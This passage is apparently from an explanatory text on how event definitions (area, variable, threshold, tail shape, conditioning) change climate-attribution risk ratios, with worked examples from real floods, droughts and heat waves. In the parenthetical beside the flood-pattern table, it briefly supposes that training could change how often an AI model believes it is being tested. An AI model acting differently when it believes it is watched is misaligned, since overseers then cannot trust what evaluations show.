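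Angélil and colleagues conclude that anyone studying extreme rainfall should justify the choice of both area and location. For heat, knowing the approximate size of the area was often enough, but for rain, two adjacent areas of equal size can give opposite results, and so can different climate models applied to the same area.

### Why large areas give clearer results

Averaging over a large area smooths out much of the local noise. In *Importance of Framing for Extreme Event Attribution*, Kirchmeier-Young and colleagues found that they could often attribute extreme rainfall to human influence when they defined the event over a large area, but that attribution was harder over small areas, particularly at the current level of warming. Because this was a perfect-model comparison, the difficulty would remain even if climate models had no errors.

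Tradowsky, Philip and colleagues (2023), in *Attribution of the heavy rainfall events leading to severe flooding*, studied the floods of July 2021, which killed more than 200 people in Germany and neighboring countries. They first examined two areas, one that drains into the Ahr and Erft rivers in Germany and one that drains into the Belgian part of the Meuse. The rainfall there had far exceeded earlier records, but the observations showed no statistically significant trend in either area. This is weak evidence that climate change had no effect, because natural variability could easily hide a trend in so small an area.

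The team then divided a larger part of western Europe into rectangles about 140 kilometers across and kept the 14 with similar rainfall statistics. It treated each year's wettest day in each rectangle as another example of the same kind of event, so a century of records supplied 1,400 yearly values instead of 100. This method, called pooling, reduces the uncertainty about the probabilities without changing the size of the event. Averaging the rain over all 14 rectangles would have turned a local deluge into a much wider and milder event.

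Pooling revealed a clear trend, with a risk ratio of 7.7 (range 2.0 to 52) in the observations and a range of 1.2 to 9 when observations and models were combined. Neighboring rectangles often share the same storms, so the 1,400 values contain less information than 1,400 independent years would, and the researchers allowed for this in their ranges. The pooled result concerns the odds of such rain at a typical place in the region, not specifically in the Ahr valley. Kendon and colleagues object that pooling assumes the same rainfall characteristics throughout a region and so cannot reliably represent local changes. The ratios from the northwestern United States show why that assumption can fail.

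### The Boulder rain of September 2013

On 12 September 2013, 231 millimeters of rain fell on Boulder, Colorado, almost twice the previous daily record in more than a century of observations. Heavy rain continued over about a week, and the floods killed ten people. Cattiaux and Ribes analyzed this event with the method they had used for the 2003 heat wave. They tried periods of one to 92 days between August and October, and areas ranging from the Boulder weather station to all of Colorado. For each combination, they compared the 2013 rainfall with the highest total from each year between 1901 and 2014.

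The rain was rarest when defined as a local, five-day event, from 11 to 15 September. Its estimated probability was 7 in 100,000 per year, a return period of about 14,000 years. On four of the five days, rainfall exceeded the median for the wettest day of the year. A one-day period would have left out the other days of heavy rain, while a longer period would have averaged them with drier days.

The FAR for the Boulder rain was typically only 10% to 25% relative to the climate of 1901, which corresponds to risk ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3. It was higher for short durations, whereas the FAR for the 2003 heat grew with duration.

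The reversal occurs because the signal is weaker over longer durations. Based on climate models, Cattiaux and Ribes assumed that each degree of local warming increases rainfall in this region by 2.5% on the wettest day of the year, but by only 0.7% over the wettest 92 days. With about 1.6°C of warming since the start of the century-long record, g is about 4% for one day and 1% for 92 days. They also assumed a tail shape for which a approaches 10 for the rarest events. With a at 10, the formula gives a FAR of about 32% for one day and 10% for 92 days, somewhat above their results because a is lower for less extreme amounts. They used the same tail shape for every duration, which limits how much a longer period could raise a. The decline in FAR with duration therefore follows partly from their assumptions, and they describe their estimation procedure as simple.

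Other evidence on the effect of duration at Boulder is mixed. *Multi-method attribution analysis of extreme precipitation in Boulder, Colorado* (Eden, Wolter and colleagues, 2016) compared the climates of 1915 and 2013 using 116 weather stations and two climate models. All the methods combined showed a modest increase in the likelihood of one-day extremes and no detectable change for five-day extremes, which agrees with the direction that Cattiaux and Ribes found. The station records alone gave the opposite order, with a risk ratio of 1.4 for one-day extremes (95% range 1.0 to 2.0) and 1.9 for five-day extremes (1.1 to 4.1).

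Those two ranges overlap so much that we cannot tell from the records which duration changed more. Five-day rain tends to be heavy at many stations at once, so the 116 stations provided only about as much information as 12 independent ones, compared with 21 for one-day rain. Comparing factual and counterfactual runs of one of the models gave a five-day risk ratio of 0.72, but with a range of 0.25 to 1.22.

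*Northeast Colorado Extreme Rains Interpreted in a Climate Change Context* (Hoerling, Wolter and colleagues, 2014) had concluded that climate change had probably made such a five-day September extreme less likely. According to Eden and colleagues, that study found more moisture in the air over the region, as expected with warming, which suggests that changes in circulation or other conditions had more than offset the effect of the added moisture. Published estimates for five days of rain in and around Boulder therefore range from a decrease to almost a doubling. This spread is much wider than the difference Cattiaux and Ribes calculated between short and long durations.

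## How the choice of variable changes the answer

Warming strongly affects heat but often has little effect on a region's total rainfall, so a disaster that involves both can have very different risk ratios depending on what researchers measure. Abnett (2026) reported in *Climate change exacerbating drought across Europe, scientists say* that drought spread across Europe in the summer of 2026 and France feared its smallest maize crop in 50 years. World Weather Attribution measured the drought in several ways and found no long-term change in April–June rainfall deficits for western Europe. But it estimated that climate change had made such dry soil about 5 times more likely there, and weather so favorable to evaporation about 80 times more likely, according to a summary by JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research center.

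Of these variables, soil moisture is the most closely tied to the damage, because maize fails when its roots run out of water. It is also the hardest to simulate. World Weather Attribution's *Increasingly hot Europe faces more Severe Droughts and Growing Challenges* notes that climate models do not always capture how land and vegetation respond, so simulated evaporation can differ from actual evaporation. It therefore reports rainfall and evaporative conditions alongside soil moisture.

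### When a new variable matters

Changing the variable does not always change the risk ratio. Suppose that a quantity Y depends only on X and always rises with it, so that Y = h(X). Then Y reaches h(x0) exactly when X reaches x0, and

Pr{Y ≥ h(x0)} = Pr{X ≥ x0}

Switching from X to Y doesn't change p1, p0 or RR if h is the same in the factual and counterfactual worlds, as when temperatures are converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A new variable can change RR only if it depends on something besides X, or if the relation between X and Y differs between the two worlds. For example, how dry the soil is depends on temperature as well as rain. The number of deaths in a heat wave depends on how well a city has prepared, which may change over the same decades as the climate.

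A simple calculation gives results similar to those for western Europe. Suppose a region's spring rainfall has not changed and has a standard deviation of 60 millimeters. Warming has raised the evaporative demand (the amount of water the air could draw from well-watered land) by 50 millimeters, and this demand has a standard deviation of 30 millimeters. If rainfall and demand vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(60² + 30²), or about 67 millimeters. For an event with a 1-in-10 chance today, the shifted bell curve gives an RR of 1 for rainfall, about 60 for evaporative demand and 4.7 for the difference. The RR is lower for the difference than for demand alone because most of the variability in the difference comes from rainfall, which has not changed.

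### Drought with and without evaporation

Two indices let researchers make this comparison for real droughts. The standardized precipitation index (SPI) measures how far rainfall over a set number of months departs from normal, roughly in standard deviations. Since the SPI only rescales rainfall, it should give the same risk ratio as rainfall. The standardized precipitation evapotranspiration index (SPEI) measures how far rainfall minus evaporative demand departs from normal. On both indices, lower values mean drier conditions.

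In *Climate change, not El Niño, main driver of exceptional drought*, Clarke, Barnes and colleagues applied both indices to the Amazon basin for June to November 2023, partly to test how much the event definition mattered. The index based on rainfall alone gave an RR of 11.2, with a range of 0.64 to 180. SPEI, which subtracts evaporative demand from rainfall, gave an RR of 36.6, with a range of 3.5 to 451. The FARs are 91% and 97%. Only the SPEI range excludes an RR of 1, which would mean no change in the drought's likelihood.

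The team also treated the drought as a 1-in-100-year event by SPI but a 1-in-50-year event by SPEI. Rarer heat or drought tends to have a higher risk ratio, so the gap between the two published risk ratios understates the effect of including evaporation. Under the team's assumption of a normal distribution that shifts with warming, the results imply a d/s of about 0.8 for SPI and 1.2 for SPEI. If the drought were a 1-in-100-year event by both indices, the risk ratios would be about 11 for SPI and 50 for SPEI.

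The figure for rainfall depends heavily on climate models. Two rainfall datasets gave best estimates of only 2.2 and 3.0, with ranges from almost zero to several hundred. A third, ERA5, gave about 135,000. Clarke and colleagues excluded ERA5 because it showed a much stronger drying trend than the other datasets, and they found no reason to trust the others less. Including ERA5 would have changed the result far more than the choice between indices.

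The relative contributions of climate change and El Niño also depended on the index. In one dataset, warming lowered the SPI by about 0.6 and the 2023 El Niño lowered it by 0.4, which the team regarded as similar contributions. For SPEI, the reductions were about 1.7 and 0.2. El Niño reduced the rain but hardly affected evaporative demand, whereas warming increased that demand considerably. The report's title names climate change as the main driver, which fits the water balance much better than the rainfall.

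In the Horn of Africa, where the rains failed for five seasons in a row from late 2020, the choice of variable determined whether researchers found an effect. Kimutai, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Human-induced climate change increased 2021–2022 drought severity in horn of Africa*, analyzed the 24 months of 2021 and 2022. Two rainfall datasets gave risk ratios of 2 (range 0.1 to 360) and 0.7 (0.1 to 5). After adding climate models, the team concluded that climate change had not altered the chance of such low rainfall over two years. For SPEI, a drought index that accounts for potential evaporation as well as rainfall, observations gave a risk ratio of 5,500 (with a lower bound of 32), and observations and models together gave about 100. *Corrigendum to “Human-induced climate change increased 2021–2022 drought severity”* (2026) corrected a sign error that affected the dataset behind the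 0.7, which changed the estimates slightly but not the conclusions.

The two-year rainfall total showed no change partly because the region's two rainy seasons had changed in opposite directions. After allowing for La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, the team's best estimate was that climate change had made rains this poor about twice as likely in March–May and about one-fifth as likely in October–December. The uncertainty range for the March–May estimate included no change.

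Researchers have to calculate evaporative demand, and their choice of formula can change the conclusion. For the Horn of Africa drought, Kimutai and colleagues used the Thornthwaite formula, which needs only temperature, because the region lacked reliable data on sunlight and other conditions. The formula tends to exaggerate how much demand rises with temperature. It classed the drought as "exceptional", the worst of the US Drought Monitor's five classes, but classed equally unusual conditions in a climate 1.2°C cooler as normal. World Weather Attribution's *Human-induced climate change increased drought severity in Horn of Africa* therefore reported that such conditions "would not have led to drought at all" in the cooler climate.

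That conclusion is less secure than the finding that warming made the drought worse. With the same weather data, the drought falls in the exceptional class in both climates under two other formulas, Hargreaves and Baier–Robertson, though it is more severe in today's climate. Every formula the team tried, including one that accounts for sunlight and wind, showed a trend towards more severe drought. For the Amazon, Clarke and colleagues compared the same three temperature-based formulas with a reference dataset, found Thornthwaite the least accurate and used Hargreaves. The choice of formula may therefore account for some of the difference between the risk ratios of 37 for the Amazon and 100 for the Horn.

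SPEI can also exaggerate how much warming has dried the ground, whichever formula researchers use. Evaporative demand keeps rising with temperature even when the soil has little water left to lose, so Kimutai and colleagues expect demand to increase more than actual evaporation in such places. In western Europe, for example, the risk ratio was 80 for evaporative demand but 5 for soil moisture.

Researchers have nevertheless studied most droughts through rainfall alone. Philip and colleagues say this is partly because models simulate the land surface poorly. Water shortage would be even harder to model, because it also depends on reservoirs, irrigation and other human uses of water. Rainfall is easier to attribute, but researchers who used only rainfall in the Horn of Africa would have reported no overall effect.

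### Air temperature and humid heat

Humidity affects how dangerous heat is, because sweat evaporates more slowly in moist air. Wet bulb temperature, the lowest temperature to which evaporating water can cool the air, accounts for both heat and humidity. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* (van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a useful compromise. More elaborate indices of heat stress require assumptions about clothing, as well as measurements of wind and sunlight that are often missing or unreliable.

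Air temperature and wet bulb temperature can respond differently to human activity. This is especially important in India, where greenhouse gases warm the air, but pollution blocks some sunlight and evaporation from irrigated fields makes the air cooler and more humid. If evaporation cools air from 44°C to 42°C and raises its relative humidity from 20% to 24%, the maximum temperature falls by 2°C but the wet bulb temperature stays at about 25.5°C. Irrigation can therefore offset the effect of greenhouse gases on maximum temperature without offsetting their effect on wet bulb temperature.

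Weather records alone cannot separate greenhouse warming from the effects of pollution and irrigation. Climate models can in principle separate them, but van Oldenborgh and colleagues found that the trends in one widely used set of models did not match India's observed heat waves. The models underestimated the cooling from pollution and left out the growth of irrigation. Estimates of p0 and p1 for Indian heat from these models would therefore be unreliable whichever index the analyst chose.

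Missing data can produce a false trend even in a simple temperature record. At Bikaner, in northwestern India, about 30% of the daily maximum temperatures from the 1970s are missing, while recent records are almost complete. Even in an unchanged climate, the number of recorded extremes would have risen by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4. An index that combines temperature with humidity needs both measurements for the same day, so its record can have even more gaps.

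### Rainfall and river discharge

For floods, the variable closer to the damage is river discharge, the volume of water that passes a point each second. Calculating it requires a hydrological model as well as a climate model. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues conclude that rainfall, averaged over the river's basin and a suitable number of days, can often replace it. In a 2019 study of the 2017 Brahmaputra flood, Sjoukje Philip's team compared the two variables and found that the choice made little difference. The formula Y = h(X) predicts this result if heavier rain over the basin reliably produces a higher river and little else affects the peak.

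Rainfall is a poorer substitute for river flow where snowmelt, earlier rain, dams or construction also affect the river. *Broadening the scope of anthropogenic influence in extreme event attribution* (Jézéquel, Bastos and colleagues, 2024) discusses a study of Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. Sebastian and colleagues simulated the flood with and without climate change, and with and without the city's growth. Climate change alone raised peak discharge by 20%, urban development alone by 54%, and the two together by 84%, which is close to the product of the separate effects (1.20 × 1.54 = 1.85). An analysis of rainfall could not have shown how much paving and building increased runoff.

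### Deaths and losses

Deaths and financial losses are even closer to what people want explained, but they depend on preparedness as well as weather. Philip and colleagues point out that preparedness often changes faster than the climate. In Paris and Barcelona, excess deaths from high temperatures more than halved after heat plans were introduced following the 2003 heat wave. In cities without such plans, these deaths stayed level or rose somewhat.

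A change like this can reverse the apparent effect of warming. Suppose that heat severe enough to kill 1,000 people in a city had a 2% chance of occurring each year before warming, and that equally severe heat has a 10% chance now. A heat plan then halves the death toll at any given temperature, so that only hotter weather, with a 1% chance today, kills 1,000 people. In the death records, the yearly chance of a heat wave killing 1,000 people would fall from 2% to 1%, and an analyst might conclude that warming had halved the danger. But if the plan were in force in both the factual and counterfactual worlds, the shifted bell curve would give a p0 of about 0.1% and an RR of about 10.

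Researchers who attribute impacts try to avoid this error by holding preparedness constant. They estimate how deaths, flooding or losses depend on the weather, then apply that relation to both the factual and the counterfactual climate. This is difficult, according to Jézéquel and colleagues, because data on past impacts are scarce and a relation based on moderate events may not hold for the most extreme ones. People also adapt during long droughts and heat waves, so the relation can change before the event is over.

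Aid can even prevent the impact that would have defined the event. Hunger and disease caused excess deaths in Somalia during the 2020–2023 drought, but the country did not reach the official famine threshold. Kimutai and colleagues link this to increased government and humanitarian aid. A researcher who had defined the event as a declared famine would have had nothing to attribute, even though climate change had made the drought about 100 times more likely. Kimutai and colleagues calculated risk ratios only for the drought and discussed conflict, food prices and aid separately.

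Jézéquel and colleagues still favor attributing impacts, since people study extreme events partly to understand how climate change harms people. But they object to studies that treat climate change as the only human cause. Such studies can obscure the role of poor planning or poverty, and local politicians can use them to avoid responsibility. They propose comparing several counterfactuals, as Sebastian and colleagues did for Houston. Researchers could then estimate the effect of a heat plan or a new housing development separately from that of greenhouse gas emissions.

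## How the threshold changes the answer

After choosing a variable, an area and a period, researchers must decide how extreme an outcome has to be to count. For heat, a higher threshold usually gives a higher risk ratio. In the shifted normal distribution, with the warming and the standard deviation both fixed at 1°C, the ratio is about 3.2 for heat that now has a 1-in-2 chance of occurring each year, 8.9 for 1-in-10 heat, 23 for 1-in-100 heat and 46 for 1-in-1,000 heat.

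A high risk ratio can come with few extra events. In a century of today's climate, warming accounts for about 34 of the 50 years that pass the 1-in-2 threshold, but only about one year that passes the 1-in-100 threshold.

Hagan (2026), in *Attributing extreme-event probability to a source variable*, found the same pattern in two real heat waves where the suspected cause was dry soil rather than greenhouse gases. Hagan used hourly data from the summers of 1979 to 2022, excluding the year of the event, to fit a statistical model of how soil moisture affects temperature. Hagan then used the model to estimate the chance of reaching various temperatures at the hottest hour of each heat wave, both with dry soil and with the soil's effect set to normal for the date.

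At a site near Paris, dry soil warmed the hottest hour of early August 2003 by about 0.7°C. The risk ratio rose from 1.02 for reaching 31°C to 1.78 for reaching the observed peak of 37°C and 2.4 for reaching 39°C. In western Russia in 2010, where dry soil added about 2.9°C, the ratio rose from 1.07 at 32°C to 10.5 at 38°C and 45 at 40°C. The Russian figures are rough because the soil became drier than in any of the summers used to build the model.

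A normal distribution with the same mean, spread and shift reproduces all of these ratios to within 3%, so the increase in the ratio at higher thresholds needs no further physical explanation. Hagan concludes that a ratio without its threshold is "underspecified" and that the shift and the spread together give a fuller description. A reader who knows both, and how rare a given temperature is today, can calculate the risk ratio for that temperature.

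### The shape of the tail

The risk ratio does not rise with the threshold for every distribution. It depends on how quickly the upper tail thins out, which statisticians measure with the hazard rate:

h(x) = f(x) / Pr{X ≥ x}

Here f(x) is the probability density, the height of the curve at x. A high hazard rate means that an outcome which has reached x is unlikely to go much further. If h1 is the hazard rate in the factual world and h0 the rate in the counterfactual world, then

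slope of ln RR = h0(x0) − h1(x0)

as the threshold x0 rises. When warming has shifted the whole distribution up by d, h0 at x0 equals h1 at x0 + d. RR therefore rises with the threshold if the hazard rate increases with x, as it does for a normal distribution.

In an exponential tail, each further degree cuts the probability by the same factor, so the hazard rate is constant. If the probability of reaching x is proportional to e^(−x/b), then RR = e^(d/b) at every threshold.

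In a heavy tail, like the one assumed earlier for rain, the probability is proportional to x^(−a) and the hazard rate falls as x grows. A fixed shift then gives

RR = (1 + d/x0)^a

With a = 5 and d = 1, RR is about 2.5 at a threshold of 5 and 1.3 at a threshold of 20. It approaches 1 as the threshold rises, because the same shift makes less difference at larger values.

When the tail is bounded, RR becomes infinite once the threshold passes the counterfactual upper limit, as happened for Scandinavia's hottest day in 2018. According to *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* (2016), an infinite RR is quite likely when the event lies close to that limit.

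The table compares the risk ratios for these tails. Every distribution has a standard deviation of 1°C and shifts by 1°C. The last three are generalized extreme value distributions with shape parameters of 0, 0.2 and −0.2. Researchers often fit this family to yearly maxima.

| Chance per year today | Normal | Exponential tail (Gumbel) | Heavy tail (Fréchet) | Bounded tail (Weibull) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
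| 1 in 2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 in 10 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 23 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 42 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46 | 3.6 | 1.6 | about 8,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 84 | 3.6 | 1.3 | infinite |

The shape of the tail hardly matters for a 1-in-2 event, but for a 1-in-1,000 event the ratio could be 1.6 or 8,700 depending on that shape. Observations are of little help in choosing the shape, because a century of records contains on average only one year beyond the 1-in-100 level. A very high ratio for a very rare event therefore partly reflects the analyst's choice of distribution.

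Attributing an event that involves several variables or places at once also requires an assumption about how often their extremes coincide. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) warns that getting this assumption wrong can lead to substantially different and potentially misleading conclusions.

Rain usually has a heavy tail, but if warming multiplies heavy rainfall by a fixed factor, as in the earlier formula, the risk ratio levels off at (1 + g)^a rather than falling towards 1.

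### Rarity across the world

*Anthropogenic contribution to the global occurrence of heavy precipitation and hot extremes* (Fischer and Knutti, 2015) estimated the share of heat and rainfall extremes over global land that is due to warming since preindustrial times. The share was about 75% for moderate daily heat extremes (a risk ratio of 4) and 18% for moderate daily rainfall extremes (a risk ratio of 1.2). For both heat and rain, the share was largest for the rarest events. With 2°C of warming, the share for moderate rainfall extremes rises to about 40% (a risk ratio of 1.7).

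The result for heat fits a tail with an increasing hazard rate. For rain, if the tail were a pure power law and warming raised all heavy rainfall by the same percentage, the risk ratio would be the same at every threshold. The risk ratio for rain changes with the threshold, so either the tail thins out faster than a power law over the range that Fischer and Knutti studied, or warming has increased the rarest rainfall by a larger percentage than other heavy rainfall.

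They argue that a global estimate is less sensitive to errors in climate models. But it does not give the FAR for any particular country. Carbon Brief's *Human activity responsible for three out of four heat extremes study finds* quotes their paper as finding the highest shares in the tropics and many island states.

### The observed value or a lower one

For the summer of 2003, Stott and colleagues chose a lower threshold of 1.6°C above average. A lower threshold gives an analyst more cases to count. Suppose that d and s are both 1°C and that an analyst has 1,000 simulated years with human emissions and 1,000 without. A 1-in-100 event will occur about 10 times in the years with emissions but only 0.4 times on average in the years without. In nearly two out of three such experiments, it would not occur at all in the years without emissions, and the estimated RR would be infinite. A 1-in-10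 event will occur about 100 times with emissions and 11 times without, which is enough for a reasonable estimate, but its RR is 8.9, while that of the 1-in-100 event is 23.

Cattiaux and Ribes find it paradoxical to study an event because it was extreme and then define it in a way that makes it less extreme. If no simulation reproduces the event, they would rather change the statistical method, by fitting a distribution instead of counting cases. They accept that some studies will reach no conclusion, and object to choosing a definition to get a particular answer.

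Fitting a distribution keeps the original event definition but makes the result depend on the assumed tail. A lower threshold avoids most of that dependence but describes a milder class of events. Anyone who sets a severity cut-off for AI misbehavior faces the same trade-off. The lower threshold also gives a cautious estimate for the observed event if the hazard rate increases with severity, because the true RR at the observed value is higher. With a heavy tail and a fixed shift, it would give an overestimate.

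The safest course is to report the RR both at the observed value and at a threshold with plenty of simulated cases. If the RR is 500 at the observed value and 9 at the other threshold, readers can see how much of the larger figure comes from extrapolation.

### A fixed temperature or a fixed return period

When analysts look for an observed event in a climate model, they can match either its temperature or its return period. The two methods give the same threshold only if the model reproduces today's climate correctly.

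If a model has the right warming and variability but is 1°C too cold throughout, heat with a 1-in-10 chance in reality has only about a 1-in-90 chance in the model. An analyst who keeps the observed temperature as the threshold will get an RR of about 22. Setting the threshold at the temperature with a 1-in-10 chance in the model gives the correct RR of 8.9.

If a model's variability is too low, using a fixed return period instead of a fixed temperature reduces the error but does not remove it. A model that understates the standard deviation by 20% gives an RR of about 25 for a fixed temperature, compared with the 18 calculated earlier for a fixed return period.

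The return period is an estimate, and often a poor one for rare events. In the normal example with d = s, the estimated return periods of 26 to 26,000 years for Scandinavia's hottest day would give risk ratios from about 14 to 106. *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* therefore recommends testing how the risk ratio changes over a defensible range of probabilities. If the ratio is well above 1 throughout that range, an analyst can make a confident claim without knowing the exact return period.

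### "At least this extreme" and "about this extreme"

All of these ratios compare the probabilities of outcomes at least as extreme as the threshold. If an analyst instead uses a band around the observed value, p1 and p0 both shrink to zero as the band narrows. Buschow, Friederichs and Hense (2024), in *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem*, show that their ratio approaches the ratio of the two probability densities, f1(x0)/f0(x0).

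For a shifted normal distribution, with the threshold z1 standard deviations above today's mean, this density ratio is

f1(x0) / f0(x0) = e^[(d/s) × z1 + (d/s)²/2]

The proportional gap between the density ratio and the RR narrows as the event becomes rarer. With d = s, the density ratio is 1.6 and the RR is 3.2 for a 1-in-2 event. For a 1-in-100 event, the density ratio is 17 and the RR is 23.

For mild outcomes, one ratio can be above 1 while the other is below 1. If d = s, a year very close to the average temperature of the counterfactual climate is 39% less likely today, but a year at least that warm is 68% more likely. Both changes occur because most years are now warmer than that average.

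Luke Harrington's *Investigating differences between event-as-class and probability density-based attribution statements* (2017) concludes that the two measures are probably comparable for most studies of extreme events, after allowing for uncertainty. They can diverge for moderate anomalies if warming is large relative to natural variability. The same happens in the normal example, where doubling the warming to 2°C raises the RR for a 1-in-2 event to 22 but the density ratio only to 7.4.

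Buschow and colleagues find that the "at least" and "about" ratios become equal far out in the tails of Gumbel and Fréchet distributions when warming changes only the position of the distribution. If warming also changes the spread of a Gumbel distribution, the ratios differ however rare the event is. With a 20% larger spread, the "at least" ratio is roughly 1.2 times the "about" ratio. There is no comparable rule for bounded tails, because they stop at a finite value.

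An "about this extreme" definition can suit an event that combines several variables, some of them unremarkable on their own, because it may be unclear which other combinations would be more extreme. Buschow and colleagues use the density ratio to measure how strongly an observation favors the factual scenario over the counterfactual one. By the convention they follow, a ratio above 3 is "substantial" evidence and above 12 "strong". The ratio measures evidence for climate change, not how often people should expect such heat.

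### Necessary and sufficient causes

Raising the threshold usually makes warming look more like a necessary cause of heat and less like a sufficient one. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, define a probability for each. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the event would not have happened without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the event, given that neither occurred. Under two assumptions,

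PN = 1 − p0/p1

PS = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0)

so PN equals the FAR.

For a 1-in-2 event with d = s, about 16 years in 100 would be hot enough even without warming, 34 are hot enough only with it, and 50 are not hot enough either way. Warming is necessary in 34 of the 50 hot years, so PN is 0.68. It is sufficient in 34 of the 84 years that would not be hot enough without it, so PS is 0.41. For a 1-in-100 event, PN rises to about 0.96 and PS falls to about 0.01, so warming is nearly always necessary for such heat but rarely sufficient.

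Hannart and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hits a person a kilometer away. PN is close to 1 because the victim would have been unharmed without the shot, but PS is close to 0 because most such shots would hit nobody. They argue that courts mainly need PN, while policymakers need both because PS helps them judge the future consequences of doing nothing. The standard of proof in a civil case corresponds to a PN above one half, or a risk ratio above 2. In the table, the risk ratio for the heavy tail falls to about 2 for 1-in-100 events, so a higher threshold can also weaken a legal claim.

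The formulas depend on two assumptions, exogeneity and monotonicity. Exogeneity means that nothing else affects both whether the cause is present and whether the event occurs. Model experiments meet this condition because researchers set the emissions themselves. Monotonicity means that the cause never prevents an event that would otherwise have happened. Hannart and colleagues consider this realistic for a broad class of climate events, and it holds exactly if warming simply adds d to every temperature.

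Monotonicity is a less safe assumption for rain, since warming could move a storm away from one valley and towards another. Suppose the yearly chance of a flood has risen from 10% to 20%, giving an FAR of 50%. If warming had also prevented all the floods that would otherwise have happened, it would have caused every flood today, and PN would be 100%. Without monotonicity, the FAR is therefore only a lower bound on PN.

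For the summer of 2003, Hannart and colleagues used the 1.6°C threshold and return periods of 125 years with emissions and 1,250 years without them, which give a PN of 0.9 and a PS of 0.0072. They picked these return periods for illustration from wide ranges (100 to 1,000 years and 350 to 2,500 years), so the 0.9 is much less certain than it looks. With a very low threshold, the event becomes a summer that is not unusually cold, and emissions were almost certainly sufficient for it but not necessary.

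In *Probabilities of Causation of Climate Changes*, Hannart and Naveau use this trade-off to choose the threshold. For a long-term trend, they maximize the probability that the cause was both necessary and sufficient, which equals p1 − p0 under the same assumptions. The maximum is 0.95 for the twentieth-century rise in global temperature. For the Argentine heat wave of December 2013, it is only 0.35, and it occurs at a threshold too low to describe a heat wave. For extreme events they therefore maximize PN instead, which often sets the threshold at the observed value.

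Cattiaux and Ribes also set the threshold at the observed value, but they do so because it reflects how rare the event was. That reason holds whatever the shape of the tail. Hannart and Naveau's rule, however, would give a lower threshold for a heavy tail with a fixed shift, because PN then falls as events become rarer.

An analyst can also raise PS by changing the period and leaving the threshold alone. Hannart and colleagues redefined the 2003 event as at least one such summer in 200 years. If p is the yearly chance, the chance over τ years is

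p* = 1 − (1 − p)^τ

This gives probabilities of about 0.15 without emissions and 0.80 with them, so PN and PS are both about 0.8. The calculation assumes that each of the 200 years had the climate of 2003. Because the earlier years were cooler, the true PN would be slightly lower and the true PS possibly much lower.

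## Conditioning on the circumstances of the event

An analyst who has set a threshold can narrow the class further by conditioning on circumstances of the observed event, such as its dates, sea temperatures or wind pattern. If E is the event and C is the shared circumstance, the conditional risk ratio is

RR(E | C) = Pr1{E | C} / Pr0{E | C}

Here Pr1 and Pr0 are probabilities in the factual and counterfactual worlds, and the vertical bar means "given". The conditional RR measures how much warming changed the probability of the event when the circumstance was present. It leaves out any effect of warming on how often that circumstance arises.

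Philip and colleagues describe a spectrum of conditioning. At one end, climate models simulate the ocean and atmosphere together and produce every kind of weather. In the middle, researchers give an atmospheric model the sea temperatures from the time of the event and let the weather vary. At the far end, they hold a model close to the weather that produced the event. Many published risk ratios are conditional to some degree. For instance, the ratios that Angélil and colleagues calculated for 58 regions apply to the sea temperatures of three particular years.

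### How often a pattern occurs and what it brings

An invented example shows how far a conditional ratio can depart from the overall one. Suppose that one wind pattern brings most of a valley's winter floods, and compare 1,000 winters in each world:

| | Without warming | With warming | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winters with the pattern | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a flood in such a winter | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
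| Chance of a flood in any other winter | 2.5% | 3% | 1.2 |
| Floods in 1,000 winters | 80 | 67 | 0.84 |

Warming makes floods more likely both in winters with the pattern and in winters without it. The valley still has fewer floods, because the pattern behind most of them has become half as common. A researcher who studied only winters with the pattern would correctly report an RR of 1.33, and one who studied all winters would correctly report 0.84. (The same reversal could occur with an AI model if a change in training affected how often the model believes it is being tested.) Cattiaux and Ribes avoid conditioning on the weather because a hazard can also become rarer under one pattern while becoming more frequent overall.

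Yiou, Jézéquel and colleagues (2017), in *A statistical framework for conditional extreme event attribution*, use Bayes' rule to split the overall ratio into three factors. They put the counterfactual probability on top, so their ratios are the inverse of RR. Written as risk ratios, their decomposition is

RR = [Pr1{E | C} / Pr0{E | C}] × [Pr1{C} / Pr0{C}] × [Pr0{C | E} / Pr1{C | E}]

The first factor is the conditional RR. The team calls it thermodynamic, because it reflects what warmer and moister air does under the same winds. The second factor is the change in how often the pattern occurs. The third, which the team calls reciprocity, allows for events that happen without the pattern. In the valley, the pattern accompanied 60 of the 80 floods without warming and 40 of the 67 with it, so the third factor is (60/80) / (40/67), or 1.26. The three factors give

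RR = 1.33 × 0.5 × 1.26 = 0.84

If floods never occurred without the pattern, the third factor would be 1, and the overall ratio would be the conditional ratio multiplied by the factor by which the pattern's frequency changed.

Yiou and colleagues applied this to the record rain in southern Britain in January 2014. They used about 17,000 simulated winters with human emissions and about 117,000 without, and set the threshold at the rainfall that had a 1-in-100 chance in the factual runs. Their pattern was a persistent westerly flow across the Atlantic, defined as a month in which westerly weather prevailed at least 75% of the time. The average is about 25%, and January 2014 reached 81%. The result was

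RR = 1.59 × 1.28 × 0.69 = 1.40

Warming had made persistent westerlies more common and their rain heavier. The third factor is below 1 because a larger share of very wet Januaries now came with westerlies.

These factors depend on how the analyst defines the pattern. When the team used a stricter definition, admitting only months whose pressure maps differed from those of January 2014 by less than 12 hectopascals on average, the thermodynamic factor stayed much the same but the frequency factor fell to about 1. January 2014 was not a typical westerly month, and warming had not made months like it more common. A different Atlantic pattern can also bring Britain extreme rain. For the same rainfall total, the conditional RR was about 1.6 under the January 2014 pattern, but the team could not distinguish it from 1 under this other pattern.

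Weather records were too short to confirm the model results. Comparing 1951–2014 with 1900–1950 gave an overall RR of about 1.2, with a range of roughly 0.7 to 2.8.

### When conditioning strengthens or weakens the result

Buschow and colleagues link the conditional and unconditional ratios in one line:

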